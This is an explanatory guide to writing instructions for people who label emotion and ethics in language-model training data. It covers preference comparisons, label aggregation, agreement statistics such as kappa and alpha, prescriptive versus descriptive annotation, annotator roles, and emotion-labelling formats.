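# Instructions for human annotators who label emotion and ethics in language model training data

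## What annotators do and how their labels train a model

Companies and researchers give annotation instructions to annotators, the people who label text for a language model, which is a program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Some annotators are specialists under contract. Others are crowdworkers, hired through an online platform and usually without special training. An annotator reads one item at a time and records a judgement, called a label, which may be a category such as "sadness", a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two replies. The instructions cover what the categories mean, which question to answer, and what to do when the answer is unclear.

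Developers need labels because, after its first round of training, a language model imitates the text it was trained on, including harmful and biased speech, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Nobody can write a formula for a kind or honest reply, so developers use people's preferences as a proxy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this reasoning as central to the method.

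### One item from start to finish

Suppose a user writes, "I missed my sister's wedding for a work deadline and now she won't speak to me. Was I wrong?" The model produces two replies. Reply A only reassures the user that anyone would have done the same and that the sister will come round. Reply B is less comfortable to read. It says the sister has reason to feel hurt and suggests a way to begin an apology.

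An annotator reads a message and two replies to it, applies the instructions and records a choice. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale has no middle step for a tie, but annotators can choose a separate option if neither reply is valid. Three to five people judge each item independently, and each writes a sentence or two of justification.

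The annotators' choices are then combined into one label. Suppose four annotators judge the wedding item on a scale from −3 (A much better) to +3 (B much better) and choose +1, +2, +2 and −2. Wang and colleagues keep the three choices that lie closest together, average them and round the result, which gives +2, meaning B is better. The fourth annotator, who preferred the reassurance, has no effect on the label. If the three closest choices span more than two points, Wang and colleagues drop the item because they assume the task was too subjective or someone overlooked something. This rule is sensible for questions of fact but much less obviously right for questions of tact or morals, where it may remove real disagreement along with careless mistakes.

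Developers add the label to the dataset, which they use to fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a message and a reply and returns a single number. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the replies that annotators preferred tend to score higher, so that the gap between two scores translates into the odds that a person would prefer one reply to the other. The language model then writes replies to new messages, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards replies that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Coyne notes that almost every question about the annotators applies to these methods too.

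This process can need relatively little human labeling. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. For each of about 33,000 messages, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies (a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons). The last stage used another 31,000 messages and no human labels, because the reward model scored the replies. The contractors' interpretation of their instructions therefore affected replies that none of them read. The training had a large effect. Annotators preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, the unmodified model, with 175 billion. Annotators who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, which is some evidence that the model had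 not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

Developers mostly ask for comparisons because people are often better at choosing between replies than at writing good ones, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) observes. Collecting many comparisons is still slow and expensive. A second survey, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), distinguishes projects that use a fixed set of comparisons from those that collect new ones as the model changes. With a fixed set, a flaw in the instructions stays in every label.

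### Other uses of labels

Annotators also write replies themselves. For InstructGPT, they wrote example answers to messages, and these pairs made up about 13,000 training examples. The language model learned to imitate the answers before training used any comparisons. At this stage, the instructions shape the model's text directly, with no score in between.

Developers can also use labels to choose which texts a model is trained on. They can train a classifier on texts that annotators have marked as toxic, then use it to remove similar texts from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project that filtered training data using trigger phrases written by researchers. The resulting models produced less harmful text but were slightly worse at modelling language in general. If annotators' labels replaced the trigger phrases, the definition of "toxic" in the annotators' instructions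 would determine which documents were removed.

The other major use of labels is testing, in which annotators score a finished model's replies to messages that were not in its training data. The instructions for testing can differ from those for training. At OpenAI, contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers explained that they cared about the second ordering, but that applying it during training would have required design decisions they were not ready to make. Anyone who reads a dataset's labels without the matching instructions would miss such a difference.

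### Emotion in a text, emotional quality of a reply, ethics

Annotators can give the wedding item different kinds of label. They can name the emotion in the user's message, perhaps guilt or hurt. They can judge the emotional quality of a reply, such as whether it is warm, cold, flattering or preachy. They can also judge ethics, such as whether the user behaved well or whether reply A excuses something it should not.

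These judgements are hard for different reasons. To name the emotion in a message, the annotator has to infer a stranger's state of mind from a few words. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with ordinary requests, since the annotators did not write the prompts and may misread what the user wanted. To judge the emotional quality of a reply, the annotator has to predict how it would affect someone else. An ethical judgement needs a standard, and people hold different ones. The judgements can also conflict. Reply A, for example, is warm but, on many views, ethically worse than reply B. If the instructions ask only which reply is better, the annotator has to decide alone how to weigh warmth against ethics, and the score by itself does not show which mattered more.

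The obvious remedy is to ask separate questions, and in the InstructGPT evaluations contractors answered a list of yes/no questions about each reply. For "Expresses moral judgment", they had to describe whether the reply moralised, while "Gives harmful advice" required them to judge the reply themselves. The researchers dropped an earlier question, whether a reply was "potentially harmful", because it forced annotators to speculate about how somebody might eventually use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the reply denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

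Some projects exclude the hardest items. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators must flag and skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice. The guidelines' example is a user who asks what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. Annotators must also flag and skip requests for help with illegal or unethical activities, even in fiction. This protects the annotators and is easy to defend, but a reward model trained on this data alone must extrapolate to the messages where emotional and ethical quality matters most.

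### The parts of an instruction document

Few projects publish the document their annotators worked from. Wang and colleagues publish theirs, which is long and has all the expected parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the HelpSteer3 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the annotator is there to do | Rate two replies, rank them, give reasons |
| Definitions | What each quality means | Coherence includes freedom from contradiction, repetition and unexplained changes of style |
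| Question | What to answer about each item | Which reply is better, and by how much? |
| Scale | Which answers exist and what each step means | Helpfulness from 1 to 5, with a description of every step |
| Examples | How a definition applies to a case | The right winner of a football tournament with the wrong date and city beats the wrong winner with both correct |
| Hard cases | What to do about conflicts and ties | Helpfulness counts before correctness, correctness before clarity; in a tie, slightly prefer the shorter reply |
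| Escalation | When to stop and hand the item on | Flag and skip items with personal data, high-risk advice or unsafe content |

Flagging is a limited form of escalation because it removes the item without answering the annotator's question. OpenAI's researchers answered questions in a shared chat room. In *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026) recommend an "I don't know" label, so that nobody has to force an ambiguous text into a category where it does not belong. The HelpSteer3 form has no such label for two valid replies that are close in quality. An annotator who sees no difference must rate the shorter reply "slightly better", and the scores do not distinguish that choice from a mild preference. A reward model trained on enough of these labels may learn to score shorter replies higher, even though no annotator preferred brevity.

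The document defines scales for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, but none for warmth, tact or moral soundness, which is a bigger gap for anyone interested in emotion or ethics. Annotators can account for these qualities only in the helpfulness score, which is meant to cover anything relevant that the other four scales miss, and the guidelines don't describe what a tactful reply looks like. Two careful annotators can therefore follow every rule and still disagree about the wedding item.

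Annotators also receive guidance beyond the written document. The contractor Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, science and coding items in HelpSteer3, and another contractor, Translated, supplied them for the multilingual items. The guidelines were largely the same, but Scale AI's annotators mostly chose "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, openly or implicitly, to give firmer verdicts, but they say that easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference.

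### Measuring agreement

The usual way to check a set of labels is to see whether annotators working separately give the same item the same label. For example, two annotators might each mark the same 100 replies as preachy or not preachy.

| | Second: preachy | Second: not preachy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: preachy | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First: not preachy | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

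They agree on 10 + 75 = 85 replies, so raw agreement is 85%. Much of that comes cheap, because both of them say "not preachy" most of the time. If the first annotator said yes to 20% of replies at random and the second to 15%, they would both say yes to 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% and both say no to 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%. Chance alone would give 71%. Cohen's kappa, the standard score for two annotators, measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

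kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Here the kappa of 0.48 is less misleading than the 85% agreement, because at least one annotator found 25 of the replies preachy and they agreed on only 10 of those. If each annotator had called half the replies preachy, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

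A percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often annotators would agree by chance. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they call quite high. If chance agreement on a choice between two replies is near 50%, then 72.6% corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of roughly 0.45.

Kappa in this form handles two annotators and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha is more general. It allows any number of annotators, who need not all label every item, and it measures disagreement as the distance between two labels. The first step is to average the distance over all pairs of labels that different annotators gave to the same item. The second is to average it over pairs drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the first average to the second.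 For plain categories, the distance records only whether two labels are the same or different. On a scale from 1 to 5, a designer can make a gap between 1 and 5 count for far more than a gap between 4 and 5. For the 100 replies above, alpha is also about 0.48. Weighted versions of kappa treat scales in a similar way, and Fleiss's kappa covers more than two annotators.

Boudoua and colleagues report the customary thresholds for agreement scores, with 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as the recommended minimum. These thresholds are somewhat inconsistent, and neither is more than a convention. Both agreement measures also become unstable when one answer is very rare. In one check of whether papers gave their annotators' country of origin, two sets of human readers agreed 88.7% of the time, but alpha was −0.052 because hardly any paper gave it.

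High agreement does not show that the labels are right. If the instructions said to mark a reply as preachy whenever it contains the word "should", agreement would be almost perfect, but the labels would only record whether the word appeared. Annotators from similar backgrounds can also miss the same things. And designers can raise the agreement score by removing labels after they are collected. HelpSteer3 has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to removing outlying choices and items with large disagreements. The figure covers only the labels that remained, so it does not measure how often annotators agreed before the removal.

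Low agreement is ambiguous in the same way. Coyne argues that agreement scores suit projects in which all annotators try to apply one standard, but not those in which annotators represent a population whose members differ. The designers have to decide which kind of project they are running before they can interpret the score.

### How much of this gets published

Readers need the instructions and some measure of agreement between annotators to judge a dataset, but often find neither. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main venues for natural language processing, the research field that language models come from. The papers made the guidelines available for 34.1% of the tasks and mentioned annotator training for 18.7%. The researchers counted 1,605 tasks, about 60%,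 with no named measure of agreement. Agreement did not apply to some of these because they had a single annotator or asked people to write freely.

Papers document annotation better than they used to. The share of tasks with published guidelines rose from 20.1% in 2018–2021 to 39.8% in 2022–2025, and the share with no measure of agreement between annotators fell from about 66% to 58%. Papers on sentiment, emotion, toxicity and similar subjects did not document their work systematically better than other papers, although the annotator's background and the wording of the question plausibly matter more in these subjects than in almost any other. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model's output documented less than papers that built a dataset.

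The figure for guidelines is less certain than its decimal point suggests. A language model extracted the data, and whether a paper had released its guidelines was one of the harder questions to settle. Human readers agreed on it 66.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.328. They were supposed to answer yes only if someone could realistically repeat the annotation from the published material. The model's prompt was more lenient and accepted a link to the guidelines even if the link might no longer work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also chose papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator", and they warn that this may favour authors who take annotation seriously. The true share of tasks with usable instructions is probably below a third among published papers, and the count excludes instructions that companies keep in-house.

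## Deciding whose judgement the label should record

Before drafting any definition or scale, the designers of an annotation project have to decide whose judgement the labels should record. Annotators could apply a written policy that sets out the designers' judgement, give their own views, or estimate what other people think. Most later choices depend on this one. If annotators apply a policy, the designers need people who read carefully, and different answers to the same item mean that someone made a mistake or the policy has a gap. Different answers may both be correct when annotators give their own views, and the designers then need the right mixture of people.

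An annotator who is asked "Is reply A too lenient?" about the wedding item might personally think it isn't, know that the company wants firmer replies, and suspect that most of her neighbours would side with the sister. She can't tell from the question which of these to report.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two main options in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, the designers write one belief about the right labels into the guidelines, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. The terms come from linguistics and ethics. In linguistics, a descriptive grammar records how people speak, and a prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should speak.

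Neither prescriptive nor descriptive labelling is better in general. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to train a model that enforces its content policy, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets that follow neither approach. They examined 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse and could not classify two of them as either prescriptive or descriptive. One of the two gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, which looks prescriptive, but a criterion such as whether a post "uses a problematic hashtag" leaves each annotator to decide what is problematic. Labels made this way don't reflect one consistent standard or clearly show people's opinions.

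To illustrate the contrast, the researchers randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20. The groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group received different instructions.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful, and disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
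| Prescriptive | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, and disregard your own feelings; detailed guidelines attached | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech; a one-sentence definition, no further guidelines | 72.5% | 0.15 |

As with the preachy replies earlier, one answer dominated, so chance alone would give agreement of roughly 67% to 71%.

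The control group is the most useful part of the experiment for anyone drafting instructions. Its members were asked about criteria and given a short definition (the post is abusive, and it targets a protected group or people for belonging to one), yet they agreed no more than people who reported their feelings. Disagreement within both groups also fell on much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with minimal instructions fall back on their own views, and that agreement comes mostly from detailed guidelines.

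That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the guidelines. The prescriptive prompt also asked for objective judgements and told annotators to set their feelings aside, while the control prompt did neither. The researchers also used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. They note that even minimal guidelines can produce very high agreement on clearer posts.

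Heineking (2024), in *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, found a similar rise in agreement for passages that might need a warning about abuse. However, the "annotators" were a language model prompted to answer as people with various demographic profiles, so the result is weak evidence about humans. Agreement also rose when the prompt asked about a specific category, such as emotional abuse, instead of abuse in general, even when it still asked for a subjective opinion. This suggests that more specific questions may be another cause of the rise.

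### Three roles for annotators

The prescriptive and descriptive options don't cover every case. A pharmacist who checks the dose in a model's reply uses her own judgement rather than the designers' written standard, but there is still a right answer. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and one of them fits her case.

In the first role, *extension*, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. They answer as they think the designers would, so the designers have no reason to keep an answer they dislike. The researchers who built InstructGPT described their project as aligning the model to their own preferences.

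Annotators serve as *evidence* when they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community believes, such as whether its members find a joke offensive.

In the third role, *authority*, annotators settle what the model should do, and their answers count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A lone annotator has no such authority, but a randomly drawn, representative group might have some if the developer agrees to be bound by it. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a company even though it hires and instructs them, since governments set up independent agencies, some of which can overrule the government.

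Each role leads to different choices at every later step. Gold labels, in the table, are answers that the designers fix in advance.

| Role | Whom to select | What the wording should bring to mind | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge too much | The designers' policy or preferences | Gold labels and agreement between annotators | A single verdict is usually enough, since disagreement is noise |
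| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | What the annotator knows | Agreement between annotators | A single verdict is usually enough, since many independent judges tend to be right |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | What most people would think | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages, since the spread of opinion is the thing to be estimated |
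| Authority | A random, representative group | Their position as representatives, and how the developer will use the answer | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

The same question about reply A could therefore take three forms:

- **Extension:** "Under the attached policy, does this reply excuse the user too easily?"
- **Evidence:** "Would most people in your country say that this reply excuses the user too easily?"
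- **Authority:** "You are one of 200 people drawn by lot to decide how this model should behave. Does this reply excuse the user so easily that the model should not give it?"

The annotator with the stern neighbours would answer yes, yes and no, all honestly. If the designers instead wanted evidence about a fact, they might ask whether the sister is likely to change her mind, and they would need annotators who know something about family quarrels.

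Coyne argues that some combinations of roles are self-defeating. A developer can't claim that annotators represent the public and also remove those who disagree with its staff, because the claim depends on the annotators' independence. Extension and evidence also conflict, unless the designers' aim is to follow the facts or public opinion. Evidence and authority can be combined, as they are in a jury, whose verdict carries weight both because it is likely to be right and because of how the court chose the jurors.

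Many instructions don't specify the annotator's role. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have interpreted these words according to company policy, their own understanding, or the community's. He suggests that such confusion may partly explain why agreement is often low in this field. This is plausible and fits the results from the Röttger control group, but he offers no experiment on annotators of model replies. He also raises a concern about honesty, because a company that advertises independent annotators while steering their answers can appear to share responsibility for harmful replies when it has kept nearly all the control.

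### Asking about a feature or about a broken rule

Designers who have settled on a written rule can use it in two ways. They can ask annotators whether a text has the features that the rule forbids, then apply the rule themselves. Or they can show annotators the rule and ask whether the text breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods give different results, although logically the results should match.

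The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and a set of guidelines for forum comments. Each listed three features, any one of which broke the rule. Dogs were banned under the apartment code if they were large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance. For each setting, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 crowdworkers labelled every item under each of two conditions. In the condition the researchers called "descriptive", annotators answered yes or no to the three features without seeing the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if any answer was yes. In the "normative" condition, annotators read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Because "descriptive" already has another meaning here, the names *feature labels* and *verdict labels* are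 less likely to cause confusion.

Feature labels produced more violations in all four settings. The share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation was less than 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals. Among meals on which the feature labels were divided, 63% had significantly different labels.

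Accumulated errors could explain some of this gap. If annotators wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time, three features will produce a false violation about 14% of the time. But annotators also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when they were judging a violation, which accumulated errors can't explain. Missing context can't fully explain the difference either. When the researchers told another group the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, its feature labels still differed from the verdict labels. In a separate check, asking for the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference.

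Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that annotators give people the benefit of the doubt when their answer would accuse someone. Wrongly accusing a dog's owner might lead to them losing their pet, which is more serious than a factual mistake about the dog.

Models trained on the two kinds of label also differed. The researchers trained some models on feature labels and others on verdict labels, then tested both sets against verdict labels for items that neither had seen. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often found violations where people had found none. On average, they lost as much accuracy as models do when 20% to 40% of the training labels are corrupted, or when 50% to 95% of the training data is discarded. For comments, switching a small model to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, while replacing it with a larger model and keeping the feature labels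 improved it by 2.12%. However, the comment models varied considerably between runs, and the difference between the two sets was not significant on every test.

The test treats the verdict as the right answer, which favours models trained on verdicts. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human rulings, but a company that wanted its rule enforced to the letter could call the verdict labels too lenient. The researchers also selected items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary data. The forum comments, the setting closest to a model's replies, had the smallest share of items with significantly different labels. Still, the direction of the effect matters for ethics labels. If annotators tick "contains flattery" and a script penalises every ticked reply, the resulting model may be stricter than the same annotators would be if asked whether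 the reply broke a rule against flattery.

Detailed guidelines alone don't remove this problem. Balagopalan and colleagues count both of Röttger's options as labelling features, because even the prescriptive group said whether a post was hate speech, not whether it violated a policy.

### Recording which guideline applies

Another weakness of an ordinary prescriptive label is that it records the annotator's answer but not her reason, so designers can't tell whether she applied the guidelines or guessed. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose guideline-centred annotation in *Let Guidelines Guide You*. The designers write a list of criteria that doesn't mention the final categories. Annotators mark every criterion that fits a text, and the designers convert the marks into categories using a table the annotators never see.

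For the wedding item, the list might include "excuses the user without mentioning the person who was hurt" and "suggests a way to repair the relationship". An annotator would choose the first description for reply A, and the designers' table would convert it to "too lenient". If the company later decides that such replies are acceptable, it can change the table without paying anyone to label the replies again.

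Ruggeri and colleagues tried the method on 200 sentences from news articles, using 12 criteria for deciding whether a sentence was subjective or objective. One pair of annotators chose the category directly, and another pair chose from the criteria.

| | Category chosen directly | Guideline-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha on the category, first 100 sentences | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Alpha on the category, second 100 sentences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
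| Alpha on the criteria, first and second 100 | not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
| Average time per 100 sentences | about 60 minutes | about 150 minutes |

The guideline-centred pair took two and a half times as long as the pair who chose categories directly, and agreed slightly less on the category, but the researchers could see which criteria they had used. The two annotators chose different criteria for 115 sentences, and for 66 of those the criteria led to the same category. With category labels alone, the researchers would have counted all 66 as agreement. The pair who chose categories directly said they relied more on their own judgement as they went on and looked at the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. The study had only two people per method, so these results are weak evidence about annotators in general.

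The extra detail also exposes weaknesses in models. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a model to match comments with the criteria in an existing dataset about sexism. By their counts, it correctly recognised 788 comments as sexist but chose the wrong criterion for 423 of them. Scoring only the category would have counted all 788 as correct.

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, point out that guideline-centred annotation takes the experts' scheme as fixed and measures how well people follow it. If the scheme is bad, following it carefully only makes the labels consistently bad. The Balagopalan study suggests that the method may also lead annotators to find more violations, because it hides the consequences of a mark from them. In that study, annotators found more violations when they didn't know they were judging any. The experiment by Ruggeri and colleagues couldn't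 have detected this effect, because its annotators judged whether sentences were subjective, which carries no blame. A project on ethics should check for the effect before adopting the method.

### Moral disagreement and carelessness

The main objection to prescriptive annotation is that it can hide a moral dispute. Suppose half the public thinks that missing a sister's wedding for work is forgivable and half doesn't. A guideline that picks one side can bring annotators close to perfect agreement, and people who see only the labels won't know about the dispute. Röttger and colleagues accept that choosing which belief to write down can shut out minority views, but they reply that people can at least examine and challenge a written standard. That is a good reply if the designers publish the standard, but the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that most don't. An unpublished guideline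 can still shut out minority views, and outsiders can't examine it. Guidelines also don't remove annotators' own biases. Röttger and colleagues cite work in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it, and they recommend a varied group of annotators even when everyone applies the same rules.

Descriptive annotation preserves disagreement but mixes it with mistakes. If one annotator in five calls reply A too lenient, she may hold a minority view or have misread the message. Getting a fair picture of opinion on a single item also takes dozens or even hundreds of people. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators but covered only 15 texts.

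*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when it comes from the nature of the task. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) draw on 132 publications and ten interviews to divide the causes more finely into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. On the wedding item, annotators might click the wrong button, find that "lenient" isn't defined, lack the facts about the siblings, hold different views of family duty, or interpret the message in light of their own family history. Harvey and colleagues argue that each cause needs its own remedy; more training, for example, won't help an annotator who sincerely disagrees.

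The simplest way to find out why annotators disagree is to ask them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, differences of interpretation, and answers that didn't really conflict. Before the review, their answers matched exactly on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they had corrected errors and set aside the false conflicts, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the annotators accepted the other reading as valid. The method relies on annotators judging their own mistakes fairly, and it is hard to use with crowdworkers who have already left the project.

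A statistical check takes less work but is easier to misread. In *ARGUS* (2026), annotators who decided whether online comments told a story had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.40. The researchers grouped annotators by how often they agreed with each other, found kappas of 0.50 and 0.61 within the two groups, and concluded that the disagreement reflected stable perspectives rather than random error. But grouping people by agreement will usually raise agreement within the groups, even if some of the original pattern was due to chance. A fairer test would form the groups using half the comments and measure agreement on the other half.

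Rair and colleagues look for faults in the scheme instead. Annotators answer a yes/no question for each criterion, and the analysis covers only texts where at least one person said yes, because easy agreement that a criterion is absent would otherwise hide disagreement. A criterion that annotators often disagree about has an unclear boundary or reflects a real difference of opinion. If criteria from different categories often appear together, the categories overlap. In their test on sales documents, a few criteria caused most of the instability, and nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. Designers can use the method to find these problems, but they still have to decide whether a disagreement calls for a better rule or for a dataset that keeps both answers.

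### Splitting the task by dimension

Coyne advises designers to split the task into dimensions and give each its own annotators, wording, checks and method of combining labels, rather than look for one annotator role that suits the whole task. He would generally leave tone to the designers' preferences, since the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Judging factual accuracy requires people who know the subject, while judging offensiveness requires evidence about what the community thinks. For politically controversial questions, he favours giving authority to a representative group.

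Different parts of Reply A would call for different people's judgement. The designers could set a policy on how warm the model should sound, and people with relevant experience could judge whether the promise that the sister will come round is realistic. It is harder to decide who should judge whether the user did wrong. Coyne holds that where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, annotators can't supply evidence about the answer, which leaves extension or authority. Extension keeps responsibility with the company, while authority avoids letting a few employees decide for everyone.

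Scoring each dimension separately takes more work, because each needs its own process. Somebody must also decide how to weigh warmth against moral soundness when the scores conflict. Coyne admits this but points out that a single overall score already contains the same trade-off. He adds that designers, experts or representatives can choose the weights.

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that a judgement about whether a rule was broken doesn't divide neatly into parts. If the same is true of judgements about replies, adding up separate scores may produce a verdict that no annotator would have given. Designers can reduce this risk by asking annotators to judge each dimension ("Is this reply warm enough for this user?") instead of listing features. They can also collect overall verdicts on a sample of replies and compare them with the combined scores before training on the rest.

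## Asking which emotions a text expresses

Designers of an emotion labeling task choose whose emotion annotators should name, what form the answer takes and how much of the surrounding conversation to show. Each choice changes the labels, even if the texts and annotators stay the same.

### Whose emotion to ask about

The sister from the wedding example might later write, "Hope the deadline was worth it." Designers can ask annotators what she felt, what most people would think she felt, what a reader feels, or what the words convey, which is a good wish if they are taken literally.

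Outsiders are poor at guessing what a writer felt. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer service conversations labelled their own emotions, and three outside annotators then labelled the same messages. Agreement between participants and outsiders was low, with an average alpha of 0.21, and in some messages the outsiders missed annoyance that the participants reported. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) also found a significant mismatch, and raises the question of whether models trained on outsiders' labels learn the writer's emotion or only an observer's impression of it. A support chatbot meant to notice annoyed customers would probably learn to miss the same annoyance if it were trained on outsiders' labels.

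Self-reports require access to the writers, so many projects label perceived emotion instead. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025), a competition for emotion detection systems, defines this as "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt". Annotators can realistically judge this without claiming to know the speaker's private state. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias et al., 2020), a dataset of Reddit comments, asked for the emotions "expressed by the writer". That wording is less clear, because the emotions a writer expresses may differ from those they feel.

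Labeling the reader's emotion is better when a text's effect matters more than what the writer felt, as with poems and headlines. The reader's emotion may also be easier to label. *PO-EMO* (2020), a corpus of poetry, and *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a corpus of news headlines, both cite experiments by Buechel and Hahn in which annotators agreed more about readers' emotions than about writers'. However, readers who agree with each other may still misunderstand the writer.

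To see how far the labels can diverge, suppose five annotators read the sister's message without the rest of the conversation. They label it twice, using the GoEmotions list of emotions. The answers here are invented, and the two instructions differ only in whose emotion they ask for:

- **Writer:** "Select every emotion the writer feels, or neutral if there is none."
- **Reader:** "Select every emotion you feel, or neutral if there is none."

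| Annotator | Writer's emotion | Reader's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anger, sadness | sadness |
| 2 | anger | neutral |
| 3 | anger, disappointment | remorse |
| 4 | sadness, disappointment | sadness, remorse |
| 5 | optimism | neutral |

If the designers keep every label that at least two people chose, the writer instruction gives anger, sadness and disappointment, and the reader instruction gives sadness, remorse and neutral. The first set would help a chatbot recognise that the sister is hurt, while the second would be more useful to someone checking how a message might make its recipient feel before sending it. For that use, the designers would also need to say which reader they mean, because the annotators are strangers and the person who missed the wedding would probably feel more remorse than they do.

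### Categories, scales and comparisons

Annotators most often answer by choosing from a list. Many datasets use some version of the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. Annotators understand these words without much training, but only joy is clearly positive, so gratitude, relief and pride all end up labeled as joy.

Instead of naming an emotion, annotators can use numerical scales to rate how pleasant it is (valence) and how excited or calm the person is (activation or arousal). Scales can record mild or unusual feelings and show that annoyance is closer to anger than to joy. But they also lose distinctions. Anger and fear get similar scores because both are unpleasant and agitated, yet a reply suited to one could be wrong for the other. Some projects combine names and numerical ratings by asking annotators to choose emotions and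 rate the intensity of each.

People often use rating scales differently, and one annotator's 2 may be another's 3. Best–worst scaling reduces this problem by replacing ratings with comparisons. Annotators see, say, four messages and pick the angriest and the least angry. Those two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two messages. A message's score is the number of times annotators picked it as angriest, minus the number of times they picked it as least angry, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared eight times and was picked as angriest five times and least angry once would score (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. The method suits fine differences in intensity, but the scores are relative, since annotators must pick an angriest message even when none of the four is angry. Each emotion also needs its own round of comparisons.

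Designers who choose categories must also decide whether to allow more than one per text. A single label is easier to analyse, but an annotator who sees both anger and sadness in the sister's message has to drop one, and two annotators who understood it identically may drop different ones. Allowing several labels is therefore the better default. It doesn't necessarily produce long lists of emotions, since 83% of the GoEmotions comments have just one label.

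### Long and short lists

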